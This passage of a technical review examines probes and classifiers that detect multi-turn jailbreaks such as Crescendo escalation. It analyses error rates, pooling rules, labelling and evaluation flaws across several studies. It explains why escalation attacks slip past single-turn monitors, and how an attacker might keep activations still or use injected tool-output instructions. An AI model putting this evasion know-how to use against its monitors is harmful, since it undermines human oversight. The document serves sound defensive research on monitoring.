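| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On human attacks against Llama, scoring one message at a time worked best. This held even in conversations with seven or more user turns, where it reached 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the full history. The researchers attribute this to dilution, since harmless messages in the window add gradient that doesn't point in the unsafe direction. The best setting still caught only 51% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. On Qwen, every setting was close to chance and the full history did slightly better than the windows, so the advantage of short windows may not extend beyond Llama.

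The Crescendo results are discouraging for combining a single-turn detector's scores across turns. Successful Crescendo attacks scored no higher than ordinary chats when each window held one message, and lower when windows were longer. The detector still recognised plain requests. When the researchers added 51 goals stated openly in a single prompt, the AUROC for one-message windows rose from 0.50 to 0.59, which implies an AUROC of about 0.83 for those 51 prompts.

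The researchers read successful attacks and offer four reasons. Crescendo messages use neutral, formal language without the markers of a jailbreak. The harmful content usually appears in the model's reply, which this detector never receives. Early harmless messages dilute any remaining cue. Finally, real WildChat conversations include emotional or provocative material that can score higher than a polished question about history.

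Part of the effect may come from conversation length. The successful Crescendo attacks had about three user messages on average, but the researchers had matched the benign conversations in length to the longer human attacks. A maximum over more turns tends to be higher. If every message in both groups drew its score independently from the same distribution, a three-message attack would outscore a three-message benign chat half the time but a nine-message one only a quarter of the time. Given the lengths in the benign sample, this alone would put the AUROC at roughly 0.4. The 0.50 for single messages might then reflect a weak signal partly offset by the length difference. Taking a maximum can't explain the 0.32 for the full history, because each conversation gets only one score.

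Differences in conversation length can also inflate a detector's measured performance. Mishra and colleagues note that in their version of the CoSafe collection, every attack has three user turns and every benign conversation has one, so counting turns gives a perfect AUROC. A running maximum or cumulative sum of probe scores would benefit from that difference even if the probe didn't detect harmfulness.

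Llama Guard 3 did worse under the same conditions. On the human attacks, its AUROC was 0.45 with three-message windows and 0.44 with all user messages. On successful Crescendo attacks, it was 0.14, 0.15 and 0.19 with one, three and all messages. The researchers attribute this to a task mismatch, because Meta built the classifier to judge prompts and replies together and they gave it no replies. That explanation fits Crescendo better than the human attacks, of which 146 used direct requests. The benign sample may also have lowered the AUROC, because a manual check found jailbreak templates and safety tests in it, which the researchers kept as part of real traffic.

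A threshold chosen on clean synthetic conversations can flag most real benign ones. The three-message detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 polished benign conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about cooking, travel and similar topics. The best threshold on that set flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations but 90.9% of the benign ones from WildChat. A developer who takes maxima over whole conversations, as Sadhuka and colleagues recommend, would also set the threshold too low if the calibration conversations were too clean.

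The study suggests that scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score so far, the easiest rule to add to an existing filter, can miss Crescendo entirely. It provides little evidence against a probe that runs in context, because those activations also depend on the model's replies.

### Requiring support from more than one place in the text

A single extreme score can trigger the running maximum, so benign text with alarming words causes false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to reduce these by requiring several parts of a text to support the alarm. They keep the 16-token averaging windows of the probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but train on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows instead of weighting each token's loss. For benign exchanges, they also penalize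 widely varying scores in the suspicious part of the text, which discourages isolated spikes. In use, the probe smooths its token scores as Anthropic's does, giving the latest score a weight of 0.1.

They tested the method on exchanges about biological and chemical weapons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it. They report a 35.55% improvement over strong earlier probes in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The gain was smaller on the chemical data, where they tested the parts of the method separately. On Llama, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, with a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points between runs.

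The rule probably doesn't require evidence from separate regions. The windows overlap, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens. One token with an extreme score raises all 16 windows that contain it, and those windows alone could fill the top eight. The improvement in the tests may come more from the change in training than from any requirement for distributed evidence. Choosing windows that don't overlap, or taking one value per turn, would enforce that requirement more directly.

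A version for conversations could average the k highest turn scores. With k = 2, the slow climb would score 0.465 and the steady benign talk 0.35, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate them. The attack with an open request at the end would score 0.50 and also exceed the threshold. But if that request came after turns scoring 0.05, the average would fall to 0.475, and a larger k would lower it much further. The developer has to estimate how many turns an attacker needs, and every increase in k helps an attacker who needs only one revealing turn.

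He et al. report that their probe still performs worse in long professional discussions full of technical terms, where benign talk can produce activations that resemble malicious planning. In the invented example, the nurse's conversation pushed the cumulative sum over its threshold for the same reason. Requiring high scores over more turns reduces false alarms from isolated words, but a legitimate conversation about a dangerous subject can score high at every turn.

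## Training the probe on whole conversations

A single-turn probe reduces each activation to one score, using a direction w fitted on isolated prompts. If escalation attacks and benign chats on the same subjects produce the same patterns of scores s_1, …, s_T, no rule based on those scores, such as their maximum, average or sum, can separate them. Some developers therefore refit w by training a full-history probe on activations from both conversations that escalate to a harmful request and conversations that only resemble an escalation.

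### When reading the history is not enough

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) reports a test close to this limiting case, with text classifiers that guard AI agents. Classifiers that used Qwen3-4B to read one turn at a time reached an F1 score of at most 0.26 and reduced attack success by only 15%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks caught.) A version that read three consecutive turns did better, and a decision-tree classifier over structured features of the interaction did best. The paper's test data deliberately spreads the signal across turns, so the result shows that reading single turns can fail badly, but not how often real attacks spread their signal this way. The single-turn classifiers also had no access to earlier turns, unlike a probe that runs in context.

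More conversation history can help a detector even if it wasn't trained on conversations. Qiu and Li's detector flagged a conversation if any turn raised an alarm. When it read only the latest message, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 51.2% of benign ones. When it read all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% but still flagged 22.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 benign conversations.

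*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combines several small text classifiers, none of them trained on conversations, and tests them on 2,400 conversations. Its best F1 score when reading a whole conversation at once was 0.704. The researchers call this notable, but it is close to the 0.667 that a detector would score by flagging everything in a perfectly balanced test set, and theirs was mostly balanced. The classifiers also accept at most 512 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the longer conversations.

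None of these experiments compared the same detector trained with and without conversations in its training data. Husieva and Alvarez come closer to that comparison. Their direction fitted on final turns separated late-stage attacks from benign conversations better than their single-turn direction did.

### From conversations to training examples

To train a full-history probe, a developer turns each conversation into several examples, one per user turn. The example for turn t is the prefix

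c_t = (m_1, r_1, …, m_(t−1), r_(t−1), m_t)

with the activation h_t at a chosen position, such as the last message token. One pass through the model gives the activations for every prefix, because attention only looks backwards and nothing after m_t can change h_t. For a ten-turn conversation with 50-token messages and 400-token replies, a single pass up to the last message processes 4,100 tokens. Ten separate passes would process 20,750. The shortcut fails if the chat format edits earlier turns, for instance by deleting the model's past reasoning, and the developer then has to run each prefix separately.

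Each prefix also needs a label, y_t, which is 1 if the latest message is harmful given everything before it. For the schematic attack that ends with "how did they do that?", the natural labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Copying one label for the whole conversation to every prefix would give 1, 1, 1 and 1, which would teach the probe that an opening question about history is harmful. The choice of labels affects false alarms, and it is often hard to say where the harm starts. *TRACE* (2026) grades harm on a scale. One grade is for conversations that are clearly heading towards harm but whose current turn the model can still answer safely, and a higher grade is for disguised requests that the model can't answer helpfully without producing harmful content. A two-class probe needs a cutoff somewhere on such a scale.

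With p_it = σ(w · h_it + b) as the estimated probability of harm for turn t of conversation i, which has T_i turns, the developer can minimise

L = − Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t [y_it log p_it + (1 − y_it) log(1 − p_it)]

The factor 1/T_i gives every conversation the same total weight. Without it, a 30-turn conversation would count ten times as much as a 3-turn one, even though its prefixes mostly repeat the same text.

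If activations encode how far into a conversation a token is, a probe trained on turn-level labels could use that position as a shortcut, even when the attacks and benign conversations are equally long. Suppose there are 100 attacks and 100 benign conversations, all ten turns long, and every attack becomes harmful at turn 8. All the harmful prefixes come from turns 8 to 10, whereas the benign ones come from every turn. Using the turn number alone as the score would give an AUROC of 0.91 over all the prefixes. The developer can remove the incentive to use this shortcut by drawing the benign prefixes from the same turn numbers as the harmful ones, and can add ordinary single prompts so that the training data still includes the beginnings of conversations.

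Hard negatives, which are safe conversations that share features of attacks, make it harder for the probe to rely on topic or on the general shape of an escalation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes training data for a text classifier, but the same approach would work for a probe. Of its 98,626 conversations, 50,287 are safe. These mix real dialogues from open collections with hard negatives that have features such as increasing complexity, polite follow-up questions or unusual length. The rest cover eight kinds of attack and include 4,986 conversations with gradual escalation. A conversation counts as a jailbreak if any of the model's replies contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. This rule labels whole conversations, so a developer training a turn-level probe would still have to find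 the turn at which each jailbreak became harmful.

The developer has to keep all prefixes of a conversation on the same side of the split between training and test data. Neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text, so a probe trained on a conversation up to turn 7 can easily classify the same conversation up to turn 8. If the developer randomly assigned 60% of prefixes to training, then for a test prefix from a ten-turn conversation, at least one of the other nine prefixes would be in the training set more than 99.9% of the time. Splitting by conversation isn't always enough, because repeated attempts at the same attack goal, such as those in Husieva and Alvarez's data, resemble one another. It is safer to split by goal, and to hold out a whole attack framework to measure how well the probe handles unfamiliar attacks.

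### Conversations in Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues trained on a mixture that included conversations and report error rates for conversations separately, which Anthropic did not do in its tests of its exchange probe. Their probes give each input one score, pooled over all its tokens, so they learn from one label per conversation instead of one per turn. Kramár and colleagues did not study whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a conversation.

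The multi-turn data are synthetic attacks that escalate to openly malicious requests, and hard negatives (benign conversations that imitate the same build-up). The team made the training set's hard negatives by "bootstrapping single turn conversations together", which seems to mean joining single exchanges into longer ones. If so, these conversations may develop less naturally than real ones. The paper lists both kinds in the training set but neither in the validation set, which the team used to choose each probe's threshold and the best of its 100 training runs.

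The table shows each classifier's error rates at those thresholds. The two columns for short prompts cover the kind of data that the team used to set the thresholds.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed multi-turn attacks | False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 1.05% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
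| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.01% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 0.3% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe (attention within sliding windows) | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6% | 0.3% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The team trains both linear probes to classify inputs by the average of w · x_j over all tokens j. The first probe also uses this average in deployment. The second instead uses the highest value of an exponential moving average over the token scores, with a weight of 0.5 on the latest token, and the team resets its threshold for the new scores. The two probes perform almost identically on ordinary short prompts and similarly on short attacks, but they fail in opposite ways on conversations. The first misses most attacks because averaging dilutes a malicious last turn with everything before it. The second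 flags three quarters of the hard negatives because it needs only a few high-scoring tokens, which a long benign discussion of cybersecurity easily contains.

The choice of pooling seems to have changed the effective threshold on conversations more than the probe's ability to separate attacks from hard negatives. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the error rates in the table imply that the two groups lie about 1.05 standard deviations apart for the linear probe with mean pooling and 0.92 with maximum pooling, compared with 2.2 for the attention probe, 1.8 for the selected probe and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Maximum pooling missed fewer attacks than mean pooling, but on these estimates it would miss slightly more at the same false-alarm rate.

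The linear probes may also do worse here than well-trained ones would. On a set of public classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network and then learns which tokens should count. Each of its heads computes a weighted average of token scores, where a token's weight depends on its own activation, and the probe adds up the heads. The selected probe does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window average, which limits dilution. An attention probe with fixed query vectors can follow a growing conversation cheaply. When a new token with score v arrives, each head updates its average A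 by

A ← A + β (v − A)

where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The probe has to store only two numbers per head between turns.

### How far the multi-turn figures can be trusted

The multi-turn test set almost certainly had 259 attacks and 61 benign conversations. The paper's appendix lists 320 multi-turn test conversations, all as attacks, but every multi-turn error rate in the main results is a multiple of 1/259 for attacks and 1/61 for hard negatives, and these two counts add up to 320. The selected probe missed 68 of the attacks (95% confidence interval about 21% to 32%) and flagged 7 of the benign conversations (about 6% to 22%). The attention probe's 3.3% false-alarm rate is 2 conversations out of 61, so the ranking of the better classifiers on hard negatives is uncertain. The intervals may be too narrow, because they assume independent conversations, and conversations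 from one synthetic generator may have a lot in common.

The appendix is also inconsistent with the main text about validation, since it lists 80 multi-turn validation conversations. If the team used them, the thresholds were set at least partly with conversations.

The multi-turn results can depend heavily on the threshold. Under the team's earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe missed 39.4% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 1.6% of the hard negatives. The attention probe missed 59.8% and flagged none, and the linear probe with the mean missed 93.4%. The team dropped this weighting because too many attacks got through. The final weighting is unclear. The stated weights make one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic count as much as ten points of missed attacks, but the combined test errors in the main results are consistent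 only with a ratio of 25.

The paper doesn't compare probes trained with and without the conversations, so it doesn't show how much the conversations helped. The team also designed new probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. During that search, they trained the candidate probes only on short prompts. They then retrained the best designs on the full mixture, including the conversations, and report multi-turn error rates only for the retrained versions.

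The benefit may have been small because the training set had so few conversations. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed in the appendix (1.3%) are multi-turn. The appendix has no row for multi-turn hard negatives, but the 41 may include some, as the 320 test conversations evidently do. If the proportions were the same as in the test set, about eight of the 41 would be benign. A probe that learned nothing from 41 examples would have only a slightly higher training loss.

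In one comparison, Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the attention probe's training set, which reduced missed attacks on long inputs from 87.9% to 1.3%. On conversations, missed attacks fell only from 35.9% to 29.3% (17 fewer out of 259), and false alarms rose from 2 to 3 out of 61. Part of the change on conversations could come from a shift in the threshold. If conversations were difficult only because of their length, training on long prompts should have helped more. This makes it more plausible that the probe needs examples of escalation, but Kramár and colleagues did not test that directly.

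They write that multi-turn data and jailbreaks are "not fully addressed by our work". Even the probe they selected misses multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones. They found that sending the roughly 8% of inputs with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone. They don't report this combination's error rates on conversations, where Flash wrongly flags nearly a fifth of the hard negatives.

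A developer could measure what the conversations contribute by training the same attention probe with 0, 41, 400 and 4,000 of them, half benign, and setting each version's threshold to the same false-alarm rate on held-out benign conversations. This would take little compute. Training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones, but those inputs ran to as many as a million tokens, and ordinary chats are far shorter. Kramár and colleagues also store activations on disk, so later training runs don't need to run the language model again. They suggest that better validation data might help to pick a better training run, and adding conversations to that data would test the idea.

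### Probes at each step of an agent's work

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the growing histories of agents that operate a computer through text commands. At each step, the agent reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes a command, and receives its output. The team ran agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks inside isolated containers.

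The researchers trained one linear probe per model and applied it at every step. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the accumulated history, just before the model writes its next command, so it predicts whether the model is about to do something harmful. The label is 1 if the command directly carries out something harmful, such as installing a hidden way back into the system or tampering with passwords. The label is 0 for every step of a benign task and for refusals within malicious tasks. Keyword rules and two language models proposed the labels, and people reviewed them. The researchers also added benign steps that copy the form of malicious commands, to stop the probe from relying on syntax, and split the data 60:40 by task.

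The error counts in the table are calculated from the team's reported accuracy and F1 scores. For Llama, these scores give a total of four errors, but the split between false positives and false negatives is uncertain.

| Model | Harmful / benign training steps | Accuracy on test steps | Missed harmful steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 355 / 327 | 99.1% | 1 to 3 of 241 | 1 to 3 of 228 |
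| Qwen2.5-7B | 140 / 188 | 97.5% | 1 of 78 | 5 of 158 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 / 120 | 95.3% | 1 of 14 | 3 of 72 |

The best of the other detectors, which included Llama Guard 4 and several large models acting as judges, reached 96.2% on the Llama agent, 94.9% on the Qwen agent and 89.5% on the Gemma agent. The comparison favours the probe, because it learned this benchmark's definition of a harmful step from hundreds of examples while the others used general rules or a prompt. One of them, AGrail, often flagged harmless commands, such as reading logs or deleting files the agent had been told to delete. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same steps would have been a fairer test of whether using activations helps.

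The benchmark also differs from an escalation attack because the user usually states the malicious goal in the first message, which stays in the context at every later step. All the harmful steps come from malicious tasks, and most of the benign ones come from benign tasks, so a probe could do very well by recognising a malicious task and then checking whether the model is about to refuse. The set for current-step detection is described as containing only harmful steps and refusals from the malicious tasks. If so, it leaves out the harmless preparatory steps needed to show whether the probe tracks the state of the interaction or just the user's goal.

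The same problem affects the most striking result, that the probe can predict harm one step ahead. The test checked whether the probe already raised an alarm at the step immediately before each harmful command. The probe did so for 12 of 13 steps with Llama and 30 of 31 with Qwen, and Gemma had no such steps. But the test included no negative examples, so these figures measure only how many positives the probe caught, and a probe that flagged every step of every malicious task would have scored 100%.

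The samples are also very small. A 95% interval for 12 out of 13 spans about 67% to 99%. Over five training runs, the averages were 96.9% for Llama and 89.7% for Qwen. The researchers' intervals around those averages cover variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having so few test steps. They say examples are scarce because these small models plan poorly and often try to carry out the whole attack in one command. They describe the result as preliminary evidence that early warning is feasible.

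Luo, Zhang and colleagues also tested the probe on a case where the harmful goal arrives later. The user's task was benign, but the output of a command contained an injected malicious instruction. The probe did not reliably flag these steps, despite its training on full histories. The researchers give no detection rate, and an injected instruction is more abrupt than an escalating conversation. Still, this is the closest their experiments come to an interaction that turns harmful midway, and the failure suggests that full-history training helps mainly with the kinds of history in the training set.

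False alarms add up over an agent's steps as they do over the turns of a chat. If the Qwen probe's rate of 5 in 158 held for every step and errors were independent, it would flag about 15% of benign five-step tasks. In the full system, an alarm triggers changes to the model's activations to steer it away from harm. With this system running, agents still completed most of the benign tasks they had completed without it: 95.7% with Llama, 91.3% with Qwen and 93.2% with Gemma. The losses combine the effects of false alarms and of the steering, which sometimes made the models repeat themselves or stop mid-sentence.

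*NeuroFilter* (2026), which detects attempts to extract private information from AI agents, also argues that probes for single inputs don't carry over directly to conversations. It scores how far activations move from one turn to the next instead of classifying each accumulated history on its own. The researchers set its thresholds by cross-validation on conversations from one family of attacks, and these thresholds were slightly too high for two other attacks, Crescendo and GOAT. The filter raised no false alarms on the benign conversations, but with OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B it needed up to seven turns to flag every attack. Even a threshold chosen on conversations can therefore be wrong for a different style of attack.

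## Adding measures of change between turns

A full-history probe scores each turn's activation separately, although that activation depends on all the earlier text. Kulkarni (2026) argues in *Latent Adversarial Detection* that this misses what distinguishes an escalation attack. The attacker builds trust, steers towards the forbidden subject, then asks for the harmful content. Each phase shifts the model's activation, so the activation should travel further over an attack than over a benign chat. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness". If this is right, a detector should measure how the activation changes between turns as well as its current value.

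*SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, gives some support for measuring change between turns. Models' safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply, which its developers attribute to context that builds up over the conversation. But scores would fall the same way if attackers held back their harmful request until the fourth or fifth turn, and a detector that scores each turn separately could catch that request.

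### Five measures of movement

Let h_t be the activation at the last token of the formatted conversation up to the user's t-th message, and let ‖x‖ be the length of a vector x. Kulkarni computes five trajectory features at each user turn.

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Drift size | D_t = ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖ |
| Cosine with the previous turn | cos(h_t, h_(t−1)) |
| Cumulative drift | C_t = D_2 + … + D_t |
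| Acceleration | D_t − D_(t−1) |
| Mean drift | C_t / (t − 1) |

At the first turn, the cosine is 1 and the other features are 0. Here are the features for an invented conversation with two-dimensional activations.

| Turn | Activation | Drift size | Cosine | Cumulative drift | Acceleration | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
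| 3 | (6, 0) | 8 | 0.6 | 13 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 18 | −3 | 6 |

At turn 2 the activation doubles in length but keeps its direction, so the cosine stays at 1. At turn 4 the activation returns to its turn 1 value. A probe that uses only the current activation therefore gives turns 1 and 4 the same score, although the cumulative drift has risen from 0 to 18. The cumulative sum of turn scores would not measure this drift either, because it uses only the scores along the probe's direction w.

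*NeuroFilter* measures movement differently. It fits a direction w to the steps between turns and adds up the movement along it. The intermediate activations cancel out:

Σ w · (h_k − h_(k−1)) = w · h_t − w · h_0

where h_0 is the starting activation. In the invented conversation, counting from turn 1, the total at turn 4 is zero for any w. If every conversation starts from the same h_0, such as a fixed system prompt, the total is a linear probe's score minus a constant. The sum then adds nothing to a full-history probe except a different way of fitting w. The developers compared it with a probe fitted to the overall displacement, and the two did about equally well. On the test conversations, the step-based probe raised one false alarm and the displacement probe none, while the displacement probe missed two Crescendo attacks that the step-based probe caught.

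Kulkarni finds that the direction of drift carries no consistent signal across attacks and only its size matters, whereas *NeuroFilter* depends on a shared direction. *NeuroFilter*'s main test covers only attempts to extract a patient's private information, and attacks with such a narrow aim could plausibly share a direction. However, its best accuracy was also over 90% on a benchmark that splits many kinds of harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

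### What the features added on synthetic conversations

Kulkarni trained separate detectors for Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each detector uses the activation from one middle-to-late layer at the last token of each user turn. After chat formatting, this is usually a template token, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at template tokens reflect refusal more than harmfulness. An XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of 300 small decision trees, then computes a probability for that turn from the activation and the five features. The detector flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

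Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the synthetic conversations, including the assistant's replies, so the four monitored models only processed finished transcripts. The training set has 1,125 conversations. The test set has 797, of which 597 are attacks of six kinds, such as building trust or splitting a harmful plan across questions, and 200 are benign conversations on similar subjects. Each turn is labelled benign, pivoting (steering towards harm without yet asking for it) or adversarial.

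On Gemma, a classifier using only the activation caught 76.2% of the attacks. Adding the five features to the activation's 5,376 numbers raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms on 7 of 200 benign conversations (3.5%). The features alone caught 89.6%. Kulkarni doesn't give the activation-only classifier's false-alarm rate beside its 76.2%, so some of the gain could come from the larger classifier raising alarms more readily at the same threshold of 0.5. Kulkarni also reports that the detector caught at least 97% of every category of attack, which is impossible if it caught 93.8% overall. Across the four models, detectors of this kind caught 89% to 96% of the synthetic attacks and flagged 0.5% to 2.0% of the benign conversations.

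The generated transcripts may contain other clues. In one sample attack, the assistant refuses to explain how to get around a security system, and the user tries again. The refusal is part of the context for every later activation, so a classifier could learn to detect a refusal followed by another attempt, which benign conversations are unlikely to contain.

Kulkarni also measured how often the detectors flagged an attack before the first adversarial turn, which they did for 22% to 26% of the attacks. He then generated 329 attacks with a longer steering phase, averaging 6.7 pivoting turns instead of 1.9, and the share rose to between 66% and 83%. On average, the first alarm came 1.2 to 1.6 turns before the first adversarial turn. But a longer steering phase gives the detector more chances to raise an alarm, and he reports no false-alarm rate for benign conversations of the same length.

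### What happened on real chats

Detectors trained only on the synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of benign chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kulkarni therefore added chats from that collection and attacks from *SafeDialBench* to the training data. The best detector, on Qwen, then caught 89.4% of attacks in a combined test set of 1,797 conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The other three detectors caught 85% to 88%, with false-alarm rates of 2.8% to 4.0%.

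The table gives the results by source. The last column covers all four models and gives the results for each source when Kulkarni left that source out of the training data.

| Source | Training attacks / benign | Test attacks / benign | Caught / false alarms, Qwen, all sources | Caught / false alarms, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 885 / 240 | 597 / 200 | 95.5% / 2.0% | 18–55% / 12–48% |
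| LMSYS | 249 / 951 | 166 / 634 | 55.3% / 5.4% | 100% / 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 300 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 100% / none to test | 0% / none to test |

The false-alarm rates by source don't quite match the reported overall rate of 2.4%. They imply about 4 alarms on the synthetic conversations and 34 on the LMSYS chats, which is 4.6% of the 834 benign conversations. The same calculation also gives higher rates than reported for the other three models.

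The combined detection rate also overstates the detector's performance. All the SafeDialBench conversations are attacks, so a classifier can catch every one by recognising the collection's style. That would explain why the detector caught 100% of them when SafeDialBench was in the training data and 0% when it wasn't. A rule that flagged everything except LMSYS chats would catch 83% of the attacks in the combined set, with a false-alarm rate of 24%.

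Kulkarni reports detection rates of 47% to 71% on the LMSYS chats, the only real ones, and 52% to 58% in his breakdown by model. Even these figures are weak evidence about escalation, because the labels come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rated each message separately. A chat counts as an attack if the tool flagged even one message, and an escalation made up entirely of mild messages counts as benign. On average, the first flagged message came about a quarter of the way through, compared with about four fifths of the way through the synthetic attacks. The test therefore largely measures how well the detector agrees with a message-level filter.

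The detectors depend on the labels in their training data as well as its sources. Kulkarni replaced the turn labels in the synthetic data with a single label for each conversation. The detectors then caught every attack but flagged 50% to 59% of the benign conversations, compared with 0.5% to 2% when each turn had its own label. One would expect this if the innocent opening of each attack is labelled harmful, especially since almost four fifths of the synthetic training conversations are attacks. Kulkarni concludes that the three-phase labels are essential, but the experiment changed both the number of classes and the level of labelling, so it doesn't show whether the pivoting label matters. Plain harmful-or-benign labels on each turn might have worked equally well.

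He also tested whether movement looks the same in different models by training a classifier on the five features alone for one model and applying it to the others. The average F1 score was 50.4%, compared with 62.7% to 73.1% when the classifier was tested on the model it was trained for. If these scores count conversations, flagging everything in the combined test set would score 69.8%, so the features alone were hardly useful even without a change of model. On the same model, they caught 87% to 93% of the attacks but flagged 57% to 74% of the benign conversations. Part of the failure to transfer may be due to scale, because four of the five features are distances and the typical length of an activation differs between models. Dividing each model's distances by its usual step size on benign chats would be a simple way to check this, but Kulkarni doesn't report doing so.

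### Movement grows with length and with changes of subject

Cumulative drift never falls, so any conversation that continues long enough will cross a fixed threshold. Changing the subject also moves the activation, so a user who asks about a recipe, then a spreadsheet and then a train timetable may move it further than an attacker who keeps to one subject. Kulkarni's threshold on cumulative drift alone caught 99% to 100% of the attacks in the combined set but flagged 29% to 62% of the benign conversations. He suggests subtracting the drift of a benign conversation on the same topic but leaves this for future work.

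His controls for length are weak. He cut the text at 4,096 tokens, but this doesn't equalise the number of turns. He also removed the turn number, originally a sixth feature, because it let the classifier use length, and detection improved by 1.2 points. But the classifier can still recover the turn number, because dividing the cumulative drift by the mean drift gives t − 1. At turn 4 of the invented conversation, this gives 18 / 6 = 3. Decision trees don't divide, but they can approximate the ratio by splitting on both features.

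Results from an earlier version of the Gemma detector suggest that this information mattered. Kulkarni compared the influence of content and movement using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. The 65,536 content features accounted for 93.9% of the classifier's total feature importance. The movement features accounted for the other 6.1%, including 4.6% from the turn number alone. Kulkarni instead stresses that removing the 1,000 most important content features lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and he infers that detection relies on movement. That is weak evidence, because the remaining 64,536 content features may carry much of the same information.

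*PsychoPass* shows how misleading conversation length can be. It ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and predicted which would succeed from the shape of each conversation's path through embeddings, vectors that represent the text of each message. This required no activations from the attacked models. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. The AUROC was 0.991 with the number of turns included and the same without it, because path length became the main predictor.

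When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. If the scores are normally distributed, the separation fell from about 3.35 standard deviations to at most 0.74. The researchers estimate that conversation length accounted for 95% of the squared separation. The remaining signal appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 after two turns. But the study has no benign conversations, so it doesn't show whether path shape separates attacks from ordinary chats.

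Some evidence suggests that movement features do more than measure length. In *NeuroFilter*'s main multi-turn test, attacks and benign conversations all had 20 turns, and the filter caught every attack within three turns. That test had only 40 conversations, though, and such early detection suggests that the attackers' aims were visible almost from the start. Kulkarni's results on real chats also suggest that his detector doesn't simply flag long conversations. It caught 53% to 58% of LMSYS attacks with at most 10 turns but only 31% to 42% of those with more than 20, and it raised fewer false alarms on the long chats. He suggests that long benign chats accumulate so much drift that an attack stands out less. The 4,096-token cap may also contribute, since a chat of 21 exchanges reaches it at an average of 195 tokens per exchange.

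### An attacker who tries to keep the activation still

Kulkarni tested robustness by editing activations directly. In the version he considers most realistic, he edited only the adversarial turns:

h_t′ = (1 − α) h_t + α h_(t−1)

With α = 0 the edit has no effect, and with α = 1 the activation stays the same between the two turns. He recomputed the five features after each edit. Detection remained at 88% to 89% with α = 0.3 and fell below half only when α reached 0.8 to 0.9. He argues that an attacker who suppressed this much movement would no longer be steering the model.

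The simulation doesn't show how hard evasion would be. An attacker chooses words and can't shrink every coordinate of the activation by the same proportion, but only needs to find wording that scores below the threshold and still gets the harmful answer. Kulkarni acknowledges that he did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and wrote messages to evade it. The figure of 0.8 to 0.9 also comes from the version that left the pivoting turns unchanged, so a detector that had already raised an alarm there would still count as catching the attack. Kulkarni also ran two stronger versions in which he edited the pivoting turns.

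An attacker might also keep the activation from moving much between turns by skipping the friendly opening and keeping to one subject, as in the schematic attack that ends with "how did they do that?" Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the answers in successful Crescendo attacks lay close to benign text in activation space, so an attack may not have to move the activation far to succeed. A single-author paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and whose main result comes from conversations the author generated himself, is not enough evidence to settle this.

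### Detectors that track the text instead

Several other detectors also treat escalation as a process. Those that read only text can work without access to the model's activations.

| Detector | What it reads | How it tracks the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni | Activations | The current activation and five measures of movement |
| *NeuroFilter* | Activations | Total movement along a learned direction |
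| *PsychoPass* | Embeddings of both sides' messages | Shape and timing of the path |
| DeepContext | Embeddings of the user's messages | A recurrent network |
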